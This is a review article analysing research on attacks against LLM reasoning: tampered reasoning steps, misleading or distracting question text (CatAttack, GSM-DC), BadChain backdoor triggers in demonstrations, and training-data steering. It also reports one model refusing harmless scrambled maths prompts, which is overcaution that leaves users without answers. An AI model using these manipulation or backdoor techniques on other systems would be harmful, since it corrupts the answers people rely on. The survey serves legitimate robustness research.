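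In one of these problems, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the original number, and the task is to find the original. If the number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. In one test, the team inserted a false statement that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 immediately rejected the statement, went back to the wording of the problem and wrote the correct relation. The model was helped by the original question, which was still intact and contradicted the false statement.

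Models usually recovered from changes to their reasoning. On the mathematical problems, they were majority-robust (right in at least five of the eight continuations) in nearly every case and for nearly every kind of change. Results were similar for science and logic. Early changes did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model was the weakest throughout. When von Recum and colleagues inserted five wrong steps in a row into logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, eight of the nine models still answered at least 84 per cent correctly. The ninth model's accuracy, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4 per cent after one wrong step to 45.6 per cent after five.

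Another model wrote the supposedly wrong steps on request, and some of them may have been correct. In the paper's illustration for the two-digit problem, the supposed error is that the new number equals both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which is the correct equation. If many of the supposed errors were like this one, the models had fewer real errors to recover from than it appears.

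### Doubt, style and length

After a change to their reasoning, the models often wrote things like "Wait, no" or "Let me refocus". von Recum and colleagues measured the share of sentences expressing doubt among the 20 that followed each change. In undisturbed reasoning, this share was 15.3 per cent. It rose sharply after most changes, and least when the inserted step was correct, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in solutions that ended correctly. The researchers conclude that doubt helps models recover but is not enough by itself.

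Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. An ordinary chat model rewrote all of the reasoning up to the chosen point without changing its content. Only 6.8 per cent of sentences in the rewritten text and 7.6 per cent in the reasoning models' continuations expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. The reasoning models adopted the assured tone of the rewritten text, and most of them then stopped sooner. A simple classifier could also tell the paraphrased solutions from the originals using the models' internal activity, with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy.

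Surprisingly, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than inserting a deliberately false statement. However, the edits differed in the amount of text changed as well as in style, because paraphrasing changed the whole solution so far and the other edits changed only one step. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from lost content. When GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases per subject with the originals, it classified 7 per cent of the mathematical ones and 8 per cent of the logical ones as not equivalent.

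Recovery also takes extra text, which adds time and expense. The table shows how much longer or shorter the reasoning became, excluding the inserted text, for the median of the nine models. It also shows how much majority robustness on the logic problems rose when von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" directly after the change.

| Change to the reasoning | Change in length, middle model | Gain from "Wait" at 10% of the solution, in points | Gain from "Wait" at 90%, in points |
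|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrase of all steps so far | −37% | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | +18% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Wrong step | +16% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Invented fact | +20% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Opening on an unrelated topic | +35% | 20.5 | 6.7 |

The models needed little extra text to reject a wrong inserted step, but they wrote more than twice as much after a harmless but irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia. Averages over all nine models are much higher because Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct. An operator who pays by the word might therefore lose money to tampering that never produces a wrong answer.

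Adding "Wait" after a wrong step helped little. It helped ordinary chat models more in Tsui's tests, but a reasoning model already tends to write the word unprompted, so it has little left to gain. The exception was the unrelated opening, which replaces the model's latest step with a sentence such as "Okay, so I need to consider" followed by another topic. When this happened early in the solution, adding "Wait" raised majority robustness on the logic problems by an average of 20.5 points. Without it, the models were therefore majority-robust on at most 79.5 per cent of those problems on average, well short of the near-perfect recovery elsewhere.

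### Reasoning that starts in the wrong place

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, reached a much less favourable verdict on reasoning models. They mainly tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Instead of interrupting the model, they wrote the beginning of its reasoning. Four kinds of text served for this:

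- rambling that contained no information about the problem
- reasoning about a different question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a solution to the right question that contained errors and ended in a wrong answer

The altered questions resemble those in SEED-P. The team also shortened some of the texts about other questions to a tenth of their length.

The models first had to judge whether such a text would help to solve the problem. They easily recognised rambling and irrelevant text, and the larger models were almost perfect on irrelevant text, but they were poor at recognising errors in a solution to the right question. When the researchers put the same texts into the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for all four kinds, and in the worst case a model lost 92 per cent of its original accuracy. Irrelevant text caused some of the largest drops, although the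 models could identify it when asked.

To see why, Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the largest model after short irrelevant openings. In 28 of them, the model continued with the other topic. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem. In 30 successes, the model noticed it was on the wrong question in 16, started over in the final response in nine, and was lucky in five. Counting "wait" and similar words would have made most of these failures look like healthy self-checking.

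Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for the erroneous solutions and the full-length solutions to altered questions, and by 2 to 13 points for the other texts. With those two kinds of solution, the models still reached at most about half the accuracy they had without inserted text. Instructing the models to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference (−5 to +2 points).

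### Why the results conflict

The studies by von Recum's and Yang's teams both test open reasoning models, including several related versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the type of model cannot explain why one team's models recovered and the other's did not. The difference probably depends more on how much sound reasoning survives the tampering. Von Recum and colleagues start from a solution the model had already completed correctly and usually corrupt one step, leaving all the earlier steps, which contradict the bad one. Yang and colleagues leave none of the model's own reasoning. Their longest texts also end with a final answer, so the model only has to repeat it.

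Von Recum's team considers it less realistic to write the first part of the solution for the model, because this ignores the model's own reasoning. But SEED assumes an intermediary who relays the text, for whom writing the first part is no harder than altering the middle. The more relevant difference is that a wrong step from a tool or a mistake by the model would usually appear among correct steps.

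The two experiments gave similar results where their methods were most alike. Von Recum's unrelated opening at 10 per cent of the solution is much like Yang's short irrelevant text. With that opening, von Recum's models gained 20 points from "Wait". It was also particularly disruptive for LG's largest EXAONE Deep model, which struggled with short irrelevant openings in Yang's tests as well. Both teams found that reasoning models cope badly when their reasoning appears to be about a different subject from the start.

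The difference between prompted and reasoning models matters more in comparisons with the SEED experiments and most of Tsui's, whose models rarely learned to reconsider in the middle of an answer. However, reasoning training does not improve every kind of checking. Von Recum and colleagues also gave models finished solutions and asked them to find the first wrong step. Of two Qwen3 models of the same size, the one trained to reason found the error in 50.8 per cent of word-sorting solutions, against 2.8 per cent for the other. In multi-step arithmetic, the subject of most experiments on inserted errors, they scored 76.4 and 76.0 per cent.

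The choice of questions also favours recovery in von Recum's experiments, which kept only problems easy enough for the weakest of the nine models. SEED's loss rates exclude only the questions that the attacked model itself had got wrong. For their erroneous solutions, Yang and colleagues used a very small model and dropped every question it solved in all five attempts. This removed the easiest questions, which works against recovery.

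Finally, the scores differ in how much moderate damage they show. If an attack left a model with an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem it used to solve reliably, SEED's measure would show a loss of 20 per cent, but the majority rule only about 6 per cent. A loss as large as the one SEED-P caused, spread evenly across problems, would still be obvious under the majority rule, because a model with a 50 per cent chance on every problem would pass the majority test on only about 36 per cent of them.

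## Can a model be misled by changes to the question alone?

When an adversary can change only the question, the model still writes every reasoning step itself, so the attack works only if the new wording leads the model into a mistake. Many of the tests involve no adversary and instead add an irrelevant sentence, change the story or use an unusual layout.

### Useless sentences, new numbers and new stories

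*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a set of GSM8K problems with one irrelevant sentence added to each. The sentence changed neither the steps needed nor the answer, yet accuracy fell. Sometimes a model made a mistake after only repeating the sentence among its steps, without calculating with the irrelevant number.

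Irrelevant sentences about a person already in the problem lowered accuracy the most. With these sentences added, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, had a "macro accuracy" of 0 on problems with more than two steps. Macro accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every altered version of it, so the model failed at least one version of each of these problems. Accuracy improved when the demonstrations in the prompt also contained irrelevant sentences.

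GSM-Symbolic (Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) changes the names, numbers and clauses in GSM8K problems. Changing the numbers helps guard against leaked test questions. But Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that when a model fails after such a change, nobody can tell whether its logic or its arithmetic was at fault.

Rewording a question can mislead a model even when the underlying maths stays the same. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrites GSM8K problems in emotional language. In one problem, a man buys three 10-ounce bags of sweets, with 30 sweets to the ounce, and repacks them in tens, which makes 90 small bags. After an excited rewording, a small Llama 3.1 model left out the number of bags he bought and answered 30. This example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing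 dice?* (2026) found a more general pattern in probability exercises. Models were almost perfect on the well-known versions but did significantly worse when a different story disguised the same structure.

### What happens as distractions accumulate

GSM-IC added one irrelevant sentence to each problem. To control the amount of irrelevant text, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a benchmark of problems generated by a program. The program links quantities in a network, picks the chain that leads to the answer and adds other quantities outside the chain. In one problem, a campus has 3 supermarkets of one brand, a science park has one more than that, of another brand, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the science park has supermarkets. The remaining sentences, about other shops, are distractors. The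 campus has 16 meat markets, but the official answer is 1 because the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5.

The team tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to 15 distractors. Its main score, step accuracy, requires every equation in the solution to be correct. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43 per cent with one distractor to 19 per cent with 15, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26 per cent to 2 per cent.

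GPT-4.1's final-answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high. A related score, path accuracy, counts a solution as wrong if it mentions an unneeded quantity, even if the model then ignores that quantity. These strict scores detect distraction well but are a poor measure of how often a user would receive a wrong answer.

The paper also fits a formula to the error rate E for m distractors:

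E ∝ m<sup>δ</sup>

For Grok, the exponent δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, which would mean that longer problems are much more sensitive to distraction, but the second figure cannot describe step accuracy. An exponent of 0.49 multiplies the error rate by almost four between one distractor and fifteen. Grok's step error rate on five-step problems was already 57 per cent with one distractor, so it would have to exceed 100 per cent. It actually rose to 81 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13.

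All these tests included at least one distractor, so they provide no baseline without distractors, but a training experiment in the same paper does. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 30,000 problems without distractors had a step accuracy of 82.0 per cent on clean problems of up to 15 steps and 35.9 per cent on distracting ones. The same model trained on heavily distracting problems scored 82.3 and 78.0 per cent. The model could therefore learn to ignore the extra sentences, but training on clean problems had not taught it to do so.

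### Scrambled text

Golikov and colleagues apply 13 fixed rules that disguise the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. One rule reverses the order of the words, one writes the text into a grid in a zigzag, and one interleaves the problem with a second one. The prompt explains the rule, so the model must decode the problem before solving it.

Averaged over the rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8. Open models did much worse, with average losses of 47 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 53 per cent for Nvidia's smallest Nemotron. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it doesn't mean the model was misled. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified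 those prompts as attacks.

Much of the loss comes from difficulty reading the problems rather than reasoning about them. Gemini solved 99 per cent of the 2024 problems when the zigzag ran along the rows, but 65 per cent of the same problems when it ran down the columns. Length limits also played a part. On one grid layout the small Nemotron solved nothing and wrote an average of 27,000 tokens, close to the 32,000 limit, so many of its attempts were probably cut off.

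In a second experiment, the researchers removed the decoding, gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt, and graded only the last. Every open model, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when it received that problem alone. The earlier problems were harmless, and the models' own correct work on them seems to have distracted them.

### Text chosen to mislead

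*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tests passages that suggest a wrong approach to a problem, unlike scrambled text, which only makes the problem hard to read. The benchmark has 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics, each with and without an added passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but is not needed. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times.

The red herrings lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points from a baseline of 58.7 per cent. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the largest drop was 27.3 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models that cannot reason. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points with or without the red herring, so it did not help models spot the irrelevant passage. The models also rated the altered problems as easier than the originals.

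In the tests where Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the share of responses with sound reasoning fell by 12 percentage points and the share with correct answers fell by 13. The final answer still followed from the written steps about as often as before. These results are what one would expect if the passage misdirects the model before it starts to calculate.

A passage of ordinary prose thus lowered accuracy more than the grids and reversals did for GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The comparison is loose because Akimitsu's average includes many weaker models in their default settings, while Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort. Even so, a plausible passage lacks the strangeness that cues a model to be careful.

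Akimitsu's passages were written for particular problems. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, found candidates by attacking a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried them on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Of 574 altered questions that fooled V3, 114 also led R1 to an incorrect response. The researchers checked the 114 by hand and found that only 60 per cent kept their original meaning, and about 80 per cent of those showed a real error. That leaves roughly 55 successes, or just under 10 per cent of the 574.

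This search produced three sentences: advice about saving money, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer might be around some wrong number. The team added each to 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often the models erred with the added sentences than on the unaltered problems. The last row is a calculation of the ratio that three harmless sentences would produce.

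| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | Smaller Qwen model trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Question suggesting a wrong number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three succeeds | 3.0 | 2.83 |
| Any of three harmless sentences, if errors are independent | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The paper's main result is a threefold increase in R1's error rate, from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. But the higher figure gives the attack three chances to succeed, while the lower one comes from a single ordinary attempt. A model that errs 1.5 per cent of the time would err at least once in three independent attempts 4.4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.985<sup>3</sup>), even without an attack. In practice a model tends to fail the same hard problems repeatedly, so the rate for three attempts with harmless sentences would be somewhat lower, but the increase is still weak evidence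 that the attack works.

The results for single sentences are fairer. According to the abstract, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of an error, but it had no effect on R1 and little on the Qwen model. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, but only to about 3%. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on probability exercises, even for models that did well without them.

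The sentences also made responses longer. In 16.2 per cent of cases, R1 wrote more than twice as much as it had for the unaltered question, though Rajeev and colleagues do not report how often this happens when the unaltered question is run a second time. Other attacks aim only to lengthen responses. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hides side-tasks in material that a model retrieves, which makes its reasoning up to 46 times as long while the answer stays right.

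### Questions on which the model is undecided

Ye, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining*, ask how easily ordinary text can move a model that wavers between two answers. They write a short paragraph for each question that connects it to a chosen answer through one or two intermediate ideas, without stating the answer. For example, to steer a model towards "lover of wisdom" as the meaning of "Dalai Lama", a paragraph can go through the idea of a philosopher. They then train the model on all the paragraphs and ask it the original questions unchanged, so strictly speaking this is an attack through training data.

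Ye and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and QuaRTz. They first asked the model each question 11 times and kept only the questions on which its second most common answer appeared at least three times. That second answer became the target. It was sometimes the right one, so moving the model towards it did not always mislead it.

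After training, the model's majority answer matched the target on 30.0 per cent of the questions. The match rate was 39.7 per cent after training on paraphrases of the questions, which largely gave the target away, and 25.3 per cent after training on different questions that call for similar reasoning. Compared with this last control, which is the most informative, the connecting paragraphs account for about 5 percentage points.

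The results don't include the untouched model, which would probably not score zero. If the model's first 11 answers to a yes-or-no question split 7 to 4, and that split reflects its true tendency, a second set of 11 would reverse the majority about 17 per cent of the time. This would happen about 38 per cent of the time for a 6 to 5 split and about 5 per cent for 8 to 3. Much of the 30.0 per cent may therefore come from inconsistency in the model's answers that the researchers selected for.

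The target of a paragraph is hard to recognise. Annotators who saw a question with its paragraph picked the target as the best-supported option only 4 per cent of the time. Random guessing would pick it at least 20 per cent of the time, since none of the five datasets offers more than five options, so the annotators may have chosen the answer they knew to be right. The study shows that subtle text can slightly influence a small, undecided model, but it provides no evidence that such text can influence a model that is sure of its answer.

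### Right answers with spoiled explanations

Jiang and colleagues suspect that models often choose an answer and then write a justification that had little to do with the choice. They call this the decoupling hypothesis, and designed MATCHA to test it by trying to spoil a model's explanation but not its answer.

The researchers make the model answer first because, in the usual order, a spoiled step tends to spoil the answer too, and there is seldom a right answer left to study. Once the model has answered, they can disturb the explanation separately. They insert stray fragments amounting to a fifth of the question's length, then replace some of them with fragments that disrupt the explanation more. A second version slightly alters the model's internal numerical representation of the text instead of the text itself, which requires access to the model itself.

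This design leaves few questions to attack. Llama 3 solved 16.1 per cent of GSM8K, which was typical of the five models in the study (9.9 to 24.8 per cent). The questions they solved are the ones a model can answer at once or guess, so they are the least suitable for studying multi-step reasoning.

The team compared MATCHA with simpler changes on GSM8K, using Llama 3. All figures are percentages of the questions the model originally answered correctly, and the last column is the remainder.

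| Change to the question | Right answer, faulty explanation | Right answer, sound explanation | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments inserted at random | 10.0 | 49.1 | 40.9 |
| Optimised string at the end | 12.7 | 65.4 | 21.9 |
| Optimised fragments in random places | 12.2 | 36.0 | 51.8 |
| Full MATCHA | 14.7 | 39.0 | 46.3 |

The full method beats random insertion by 4.7 points, which is about 10 of the 212 questions. The paper reports variation of 5 to 6 points either way for the two optimised alternatives in the middle rows, so their ranking means little.

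Most of the damage is therefore a sign of fragility. Random fragments are not designed to mislead, yet they turned four in ten right answers wrong. Even the optimised fragments do not steer the model towards a particular output, because any faulty explanation counts as a success. The paper's title, *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, is also hard to reconcile with the last column, where nearly half of Llama 3's right answers became wrong under MATCHA.

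Some of the insertions damage the question. In one example, a stray word splits the number of doughnuts, 48, into a 4 and an 8, and the model's explanation starts from the wrong quantity. A person might hesitate there too. The scoring also seems to contain mistakes. Two of the eight arithmetic examples that Jiang and colleagues print as successes begin with a wrong answer: 15 puppies instead of 12, and an average heel height of 3.2 inches instead of 3. The explanation in the puppy example correctly arrives at 12, which is the reverse of what the test is meant to find.

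Jiang and colleagues also gave the successful questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and report "non-trivial" transfer. Questions altered to disrupt Qwen 2.5 were especially effective on GPT-4o in arithmetic. Random insertions already produce much of the effect, but the transfer test does not include randomly altered questions for comparison. It therefore cannot show whether the optimisation carries over or whether GPT-4o handles any stray text badly.

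### What an explanation written afterwards can show

When a model gives its answer before its explanation, a faulty explanation may mean that the model guessed, or that it calculated correctly internally but described the calculation badly. MATCHA cannot distinguish between these cases.

Including an answer in the question also affects the reasoning a model writes. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gives models a wrong answer and asks for the reasoning a student might have followed to reach it. The models often solved the problem correctly and then changed the result to match the wrong answer. In one case, a model derived 18 and arbitrarily revised the calculation to get 36. In another, a model found 10 and subtracted without reason to reach 4. Such steps show that the stated answer influenced the model, but they don't explain how that answer arose.

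MATCHA is still informative about the common situation in which someone asks a chatbot for an answer and then for the reasons. The reasons may be unsound even when the answer is right, and minor typing errors could make that more likely. Testing whether an answer depends on the steps before it requires experiments that let the model reason first and then alter the steps, as von Recum and colleagues did. Even when the steps come first, the answer may not follow from them. MirageBackdoor, for example, trains models to write sound steps and then give a wrong answer.

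## Are some kinds of reasoning easier to steer than others?

With GPT-4, the phrase trigger and one chain of thought per question, BadChain produced its target answer on 90.3 per cent of GSM8K problems but only 47.7 per cent of MATH problems. Competition algebra might therefore seem to resist the attack better than grade-school arithmetic. But the planted rule needs a right answer to work on, and GPT-4 solves fewer of the MATH problems to begin with. Dividing the share of target answers by the model's accuracy with honest demonstrations allows for this:

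normalised ASRt = ASRt ÷ accuracy without an attack

The table applies the formula to the GPT-4 results of Xiang and colleagues.

| Dataset | ASRt | Accuracy without an attack | Normalised ASRt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 91.2 | 0.99 |
| MATH | 47.7 | 71.5 | 0.67 |
| ASDiv | 88.8 | 91.4 | 0.97 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86.7 | 86.2 | 1.01 |
| StrategyQA | 80.1 | 82.8 | 0.97 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 89.0 | 97.0 | 0.92 |

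The raw rates span 43 percentage points. After the division, five of the six datasets, which include arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, lie between 0.92 and 1.01. The value for CommonsenseQA can exceed 1 because the two figures come from separate runs and a few mistakes match the target by chance. For GPT-4, the differences between the three kinds of reasoning mostly reflect how many questions of each kind it can answer.

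MATH remains an exception. GPT-4 wrote the planted step in 95.3 per cent of its solutions there, so it did not ignore the planted rule. If it had solved 71.5 per cent of the problems and applied the rule correctly to 95.3 per cent of those, it would have hit the target on about 68 per cent. It fell 20 points short of that, probably because of slips in the algebra or in the final multiplication, as multiplying 2.1 by a fraction is harder than multiplying it by 72. With a majority vote over ten attempts, the normalised rate rises to 0.78, so some of the slips were random.

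### The order changes with the model and the trigger

The same calculation for the other three models, again with the phrase trigger and a single chain of thought, gives much less even results.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| MATH | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| ASDiv | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| StrategyQA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
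| Last-letter concatenation | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

MATH is the hardest dataset to steer for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but the second easiest for PaLM 2. The name puzzles are among the easiest for GPT-3.5 but are the hardest for PaLM 2. Only StrategyQA ranks the same for all three models, as the easiest of the six datasets. Part of its lead comes from the yes-or-no format, because an attack that did nothing would still score between 0.30 and 0.36 there. Subtracting that score from both ASRt and accuracy lowers the three StrategyQA values to 0.89, 0.91 and 0.85. GPT-3.5 is then as easy to steer on the name puzzles as on StrategyQA, and Llama 2 is almost as easy to steer on CommonsenseQA. Turning a yes into a no also takes no calculation, so a model that has adopted the planted rule can hardly get it wrong.

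The attack also differed between datasets. On StrategyQA, Xiang and colleagues tampered with five of the six demonstrations for every model, but for GPT-4 they tampered with only half of the demonstrations on GSM8K, ASDiv and the name puzzles. The trigger phrase varied too. The one used for GPT-4 on StrategyQA evoked a parallel world, which already suggests reversed facts. This seems to have made little difference, since the meaningless symbol trigger did about as well (80.4 per cent against 80.1).

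Changing the trigger can reverse which of two datasets is easier to steer. A side test used short strings of letters as triggers on 100 questions per dataset. With one string, GPT-4 wrote the planted step in 78 per cent of its GSM8K solutions and all of its StrategyQA solutions. With another, it did so in 94 per cent of GSM8K solutions and 69 per cent of StrategyQA solutions. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

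The replication by Li and colleagues found a wider gap within a single domain. With honest demonstrations, Llama 3 70B solves 88.5 per cent of GSM8K and 89.4 per cent of ASDiv, but its normalised ASRt is 0.95 on GSM8K and 0.22 on ASDiv. Both datasets consist of school word problems and the model solves most of each, so neither subject nor ability explains the difference. Commonsense results vary just as much, with the share of CommonsenseQA solutions that contain the planted step ranging from 12.9 to 98.9 per cent across the five Llama models. If two sets of word problems can differ this much for unknown reasons, a smaller gap between arithmetic and commonsense is weak evidence of a difference between domains.

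### Where the trigger stands in the question

In one BadChain experiment, arithmetic does seem to differ from the other domains. Using GPT-4, the symbol trigger and 100 questions per dataset, Xiang and colleagues moved the trigger from the end of the victim's question to the beginning or middle without changing the demonstrations. In a further test, they also put the trigger in the middle of the question in the demonstrations. The figures are the shares of solutions that contain the planted step.

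| Dataset | End (usual position) | Beginning | Middle | Middle in demonstrations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 65.9 |
| MATH | 82.4 | 75.0 | 46.0 | 89.8 |
| ASDiv | 95.6 | 27.0 | 17.0 | 88.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| StrategyQA | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 92.6 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 87.7 |

Moving the trigger to the middle almost stopped the attack on GSM8K but had no visible effect on how often the planted step appeared in the three non-arithmetic datasets. When the demonstrations also had the trigger in the middle, the planted step appeared in two thirds of GSM8K solutions and nearly nine tenths of ASDiv solutions (last column), so arithmetic problems are not immune to a trigger there. On word problems, GPT-4 seems to have learned the trigger together with its position.

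Xiang and colleagues do not explain why this happened only in arithmetic. The length of the questions may matter. A GSM8K problem runs to several sentences, so a trigger in the middle is surrounded by facts, while a StrategyQA question or a name puzzle is usually a single sentence. MATH problems are often short too, and MATH lost the least of the arithmetic datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the trigger's usual position is already in the middle of the text, since the answer options follow it. And with only one honest demonstration on StrategyQA, GPT-4 had little evidence about when the rule should not apply. Nobody has tested these explanations.

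Trigger position had some effect on CommonsenseQA. GPT-4 reached the target option on only 22 per cent of questions with the trigger in the middle, and on 18 per cent when the demonstrations were changed to match. The test has limited practical value for defending arithmetic reasoning, since an adversary who can insert the trigger can usually choose where it goes.

### Which dataset is weakest depends on the attack

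Peng and colleagues ran several attacks on the same model and the same four datasets, which allows a cleaner comparison. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's originally correct answers that became wrong under attack when the prompt contained no demonstrations.

| Attack | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer first | 24.9 | 21.2 | 10.9 | 47.3 |
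| A false answer first | 30.7 | 23.7 | 17.7 | 44.7 |
| A correct opening with one altered step (SEED-S) | 21.5 | 17.2 | 8.1 | 37.2 |
| An opening from an altered problem (SEED-P) | 28.6 | 19.1 | 60.5 | 45.0 |
| SEED-P with the answer-first instruction | 32.6 | 29.5 | 51.2 | 48.2 |

Whether commonsense questions are easier to attack than arithmetic depends on the attack. CommonsenseQA is the most robust dataset against the first three attacks and the least robust against the last two. With the answer-first instruction, SEED-P overturned 51.2 per cent of the correct answers on CommonsenseQA and 29.5 per cent on GSM8K. Making the model answer first without planted text overturned 10.9 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 21.2 per cent on GSM8K.

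The answer-first attack probably does little on CommonsenseQA because it only removes the reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning adds almost nothing on this dataset. Of the four datasets, CommonsenseQA showed the smallest loss for all four models, with and without demonstrations.

SEED-P works differently on multiple-choice questions. The adversary's helper model picks one of the listed options and writes a new question to which that option is the answer, so the planted opening supports an answer the victim model can choose. In a word problem, the numbers in the original question contradict the opening. Commonsense questions seldom contain anything that definite, and several of their options are plausible by design. This may be why GPT-4o followed the opening so often, but the effect is less consistent than the previous one. With the answer-first instruction added, CommonsenseQA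 was the most vulnerable dataset in only two of the eight combinations of model and prompt, and the least vulnerable in three.

Fixed options also give SEED-P a way to fail that open answers do not have. The helper first solves the original question in order to choose a different answer. If it gets the question wrong, it may pick the right option by accident. Peng and colleagues put the probability at

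(1 − P) ÷ (K − 1)

where P is the helper's accuracy and K the number of options. For a helper that is right 80 per cent of the time on five options, this is 5 per cent.

MathQA and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice, so comparing them keeps the answer format roughly constant. When one reasoning step was altered, GPT-4o lost 37.2 per cent of its correct answers on MathQA but 8.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Under SEED-P the order reverses, although the gap depends on the measure. GPT-4o's accuracy roughly halved on both, from 89.6 to 45.2 per cent on MathQA and from 73.4 to 35.4 per cent on CommonsenseQA. GSM8K and MathQA, the two mathematical datasets with the highest clean accuracy, differ more under SEED-P than MathQA and CommonsenseQA do on either measure. MathQA's faulty answer key may account for some of that difference.

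### Longer problems and everyday knowledge

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the MATCHA tests that multi-step and commonsense reasoning are more fragile than single-step logic. They compared GSM8K and StrategyQA with SingleEq, a set of 508 one-step word problems. The table shows their results for inserting fragments into the question, averaged over five models and given as percentages of originally correct answers.

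| Result after the insertion | SingleEq | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound explanation | 55.0 | 28.4 | 58.8 |
| Right answer, faulty explanation | 5.8 | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| Wrong answer | 39.2 | 60.0 | 27.7 |

The claim about multi-step problems has some support. All five models kept fewer sound solutions on GSM8K than on SingleEq, even though the researchers optimised at most a quarter of the inserted fragments on GSM8K, compared with up to half on the other datasets. Models would do worse on longer problems even if each step were equally robust. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a disturbance, an eight-step solution survives 66 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup>).

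But when they had to answer first, the models solved 71 to 85 per cent of SingleEq problems and, as noted earlier, few GSM8K problems, so many of the correct GSM8K answers may have been guesses that any change could upset. The version of MATCHA that alters the model's internal representation of the text gives the opposite result for three of the five models, which kept far more sound solutions on GSM8K than on SingleEq. That comparison is no more reliable, because the researchers allowed a change of 0.5 per cent on GSM8K, 2 per cent on SingleEq and 3 per cent on StrategyQA.

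The claim about commonsense is weaker. On average, the models kept slightly more sound solutions on StrategyQA than on SingleEq and lost fewer answers. Only the rate of faulty explanations was higher, and guessing could account for it. The small version of DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest rate at 18.9 per cent, answered 56.2 per cent of the StrategyQA questions correctly before the attack. A model that knew 12.4 per cent of the answers and guessed yes or no at random for the rest would score the same, and 78 per cent of its correct answers would be guesses. Unsound explanations for guesses are little evidence of how commonsense reasoning responds to tampering.

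The effect of NoRa's noisy demonstrations varied widely between tasks. The next table gives Zhou and colleagues' GPT-3.5 results, averaged over the three noise levels. The first two columns of figures are robustness ratios. The third shows how many points of accuracy clean demonstrations add compared with no demonstrations, and the fourth shows how many points inaccurate thoughts then remove.

| Task | Ratio, irrelevant thoughts | Ratio, inaccurate thoughts | Gain from clean demonstrations | Loss from inaccurate thoughts |
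|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 0.69 | 0.28 | 39.2 | 33.3 |
| Base-11 addition | 0.61 | 0.34 | 18.4 | 15.8 |
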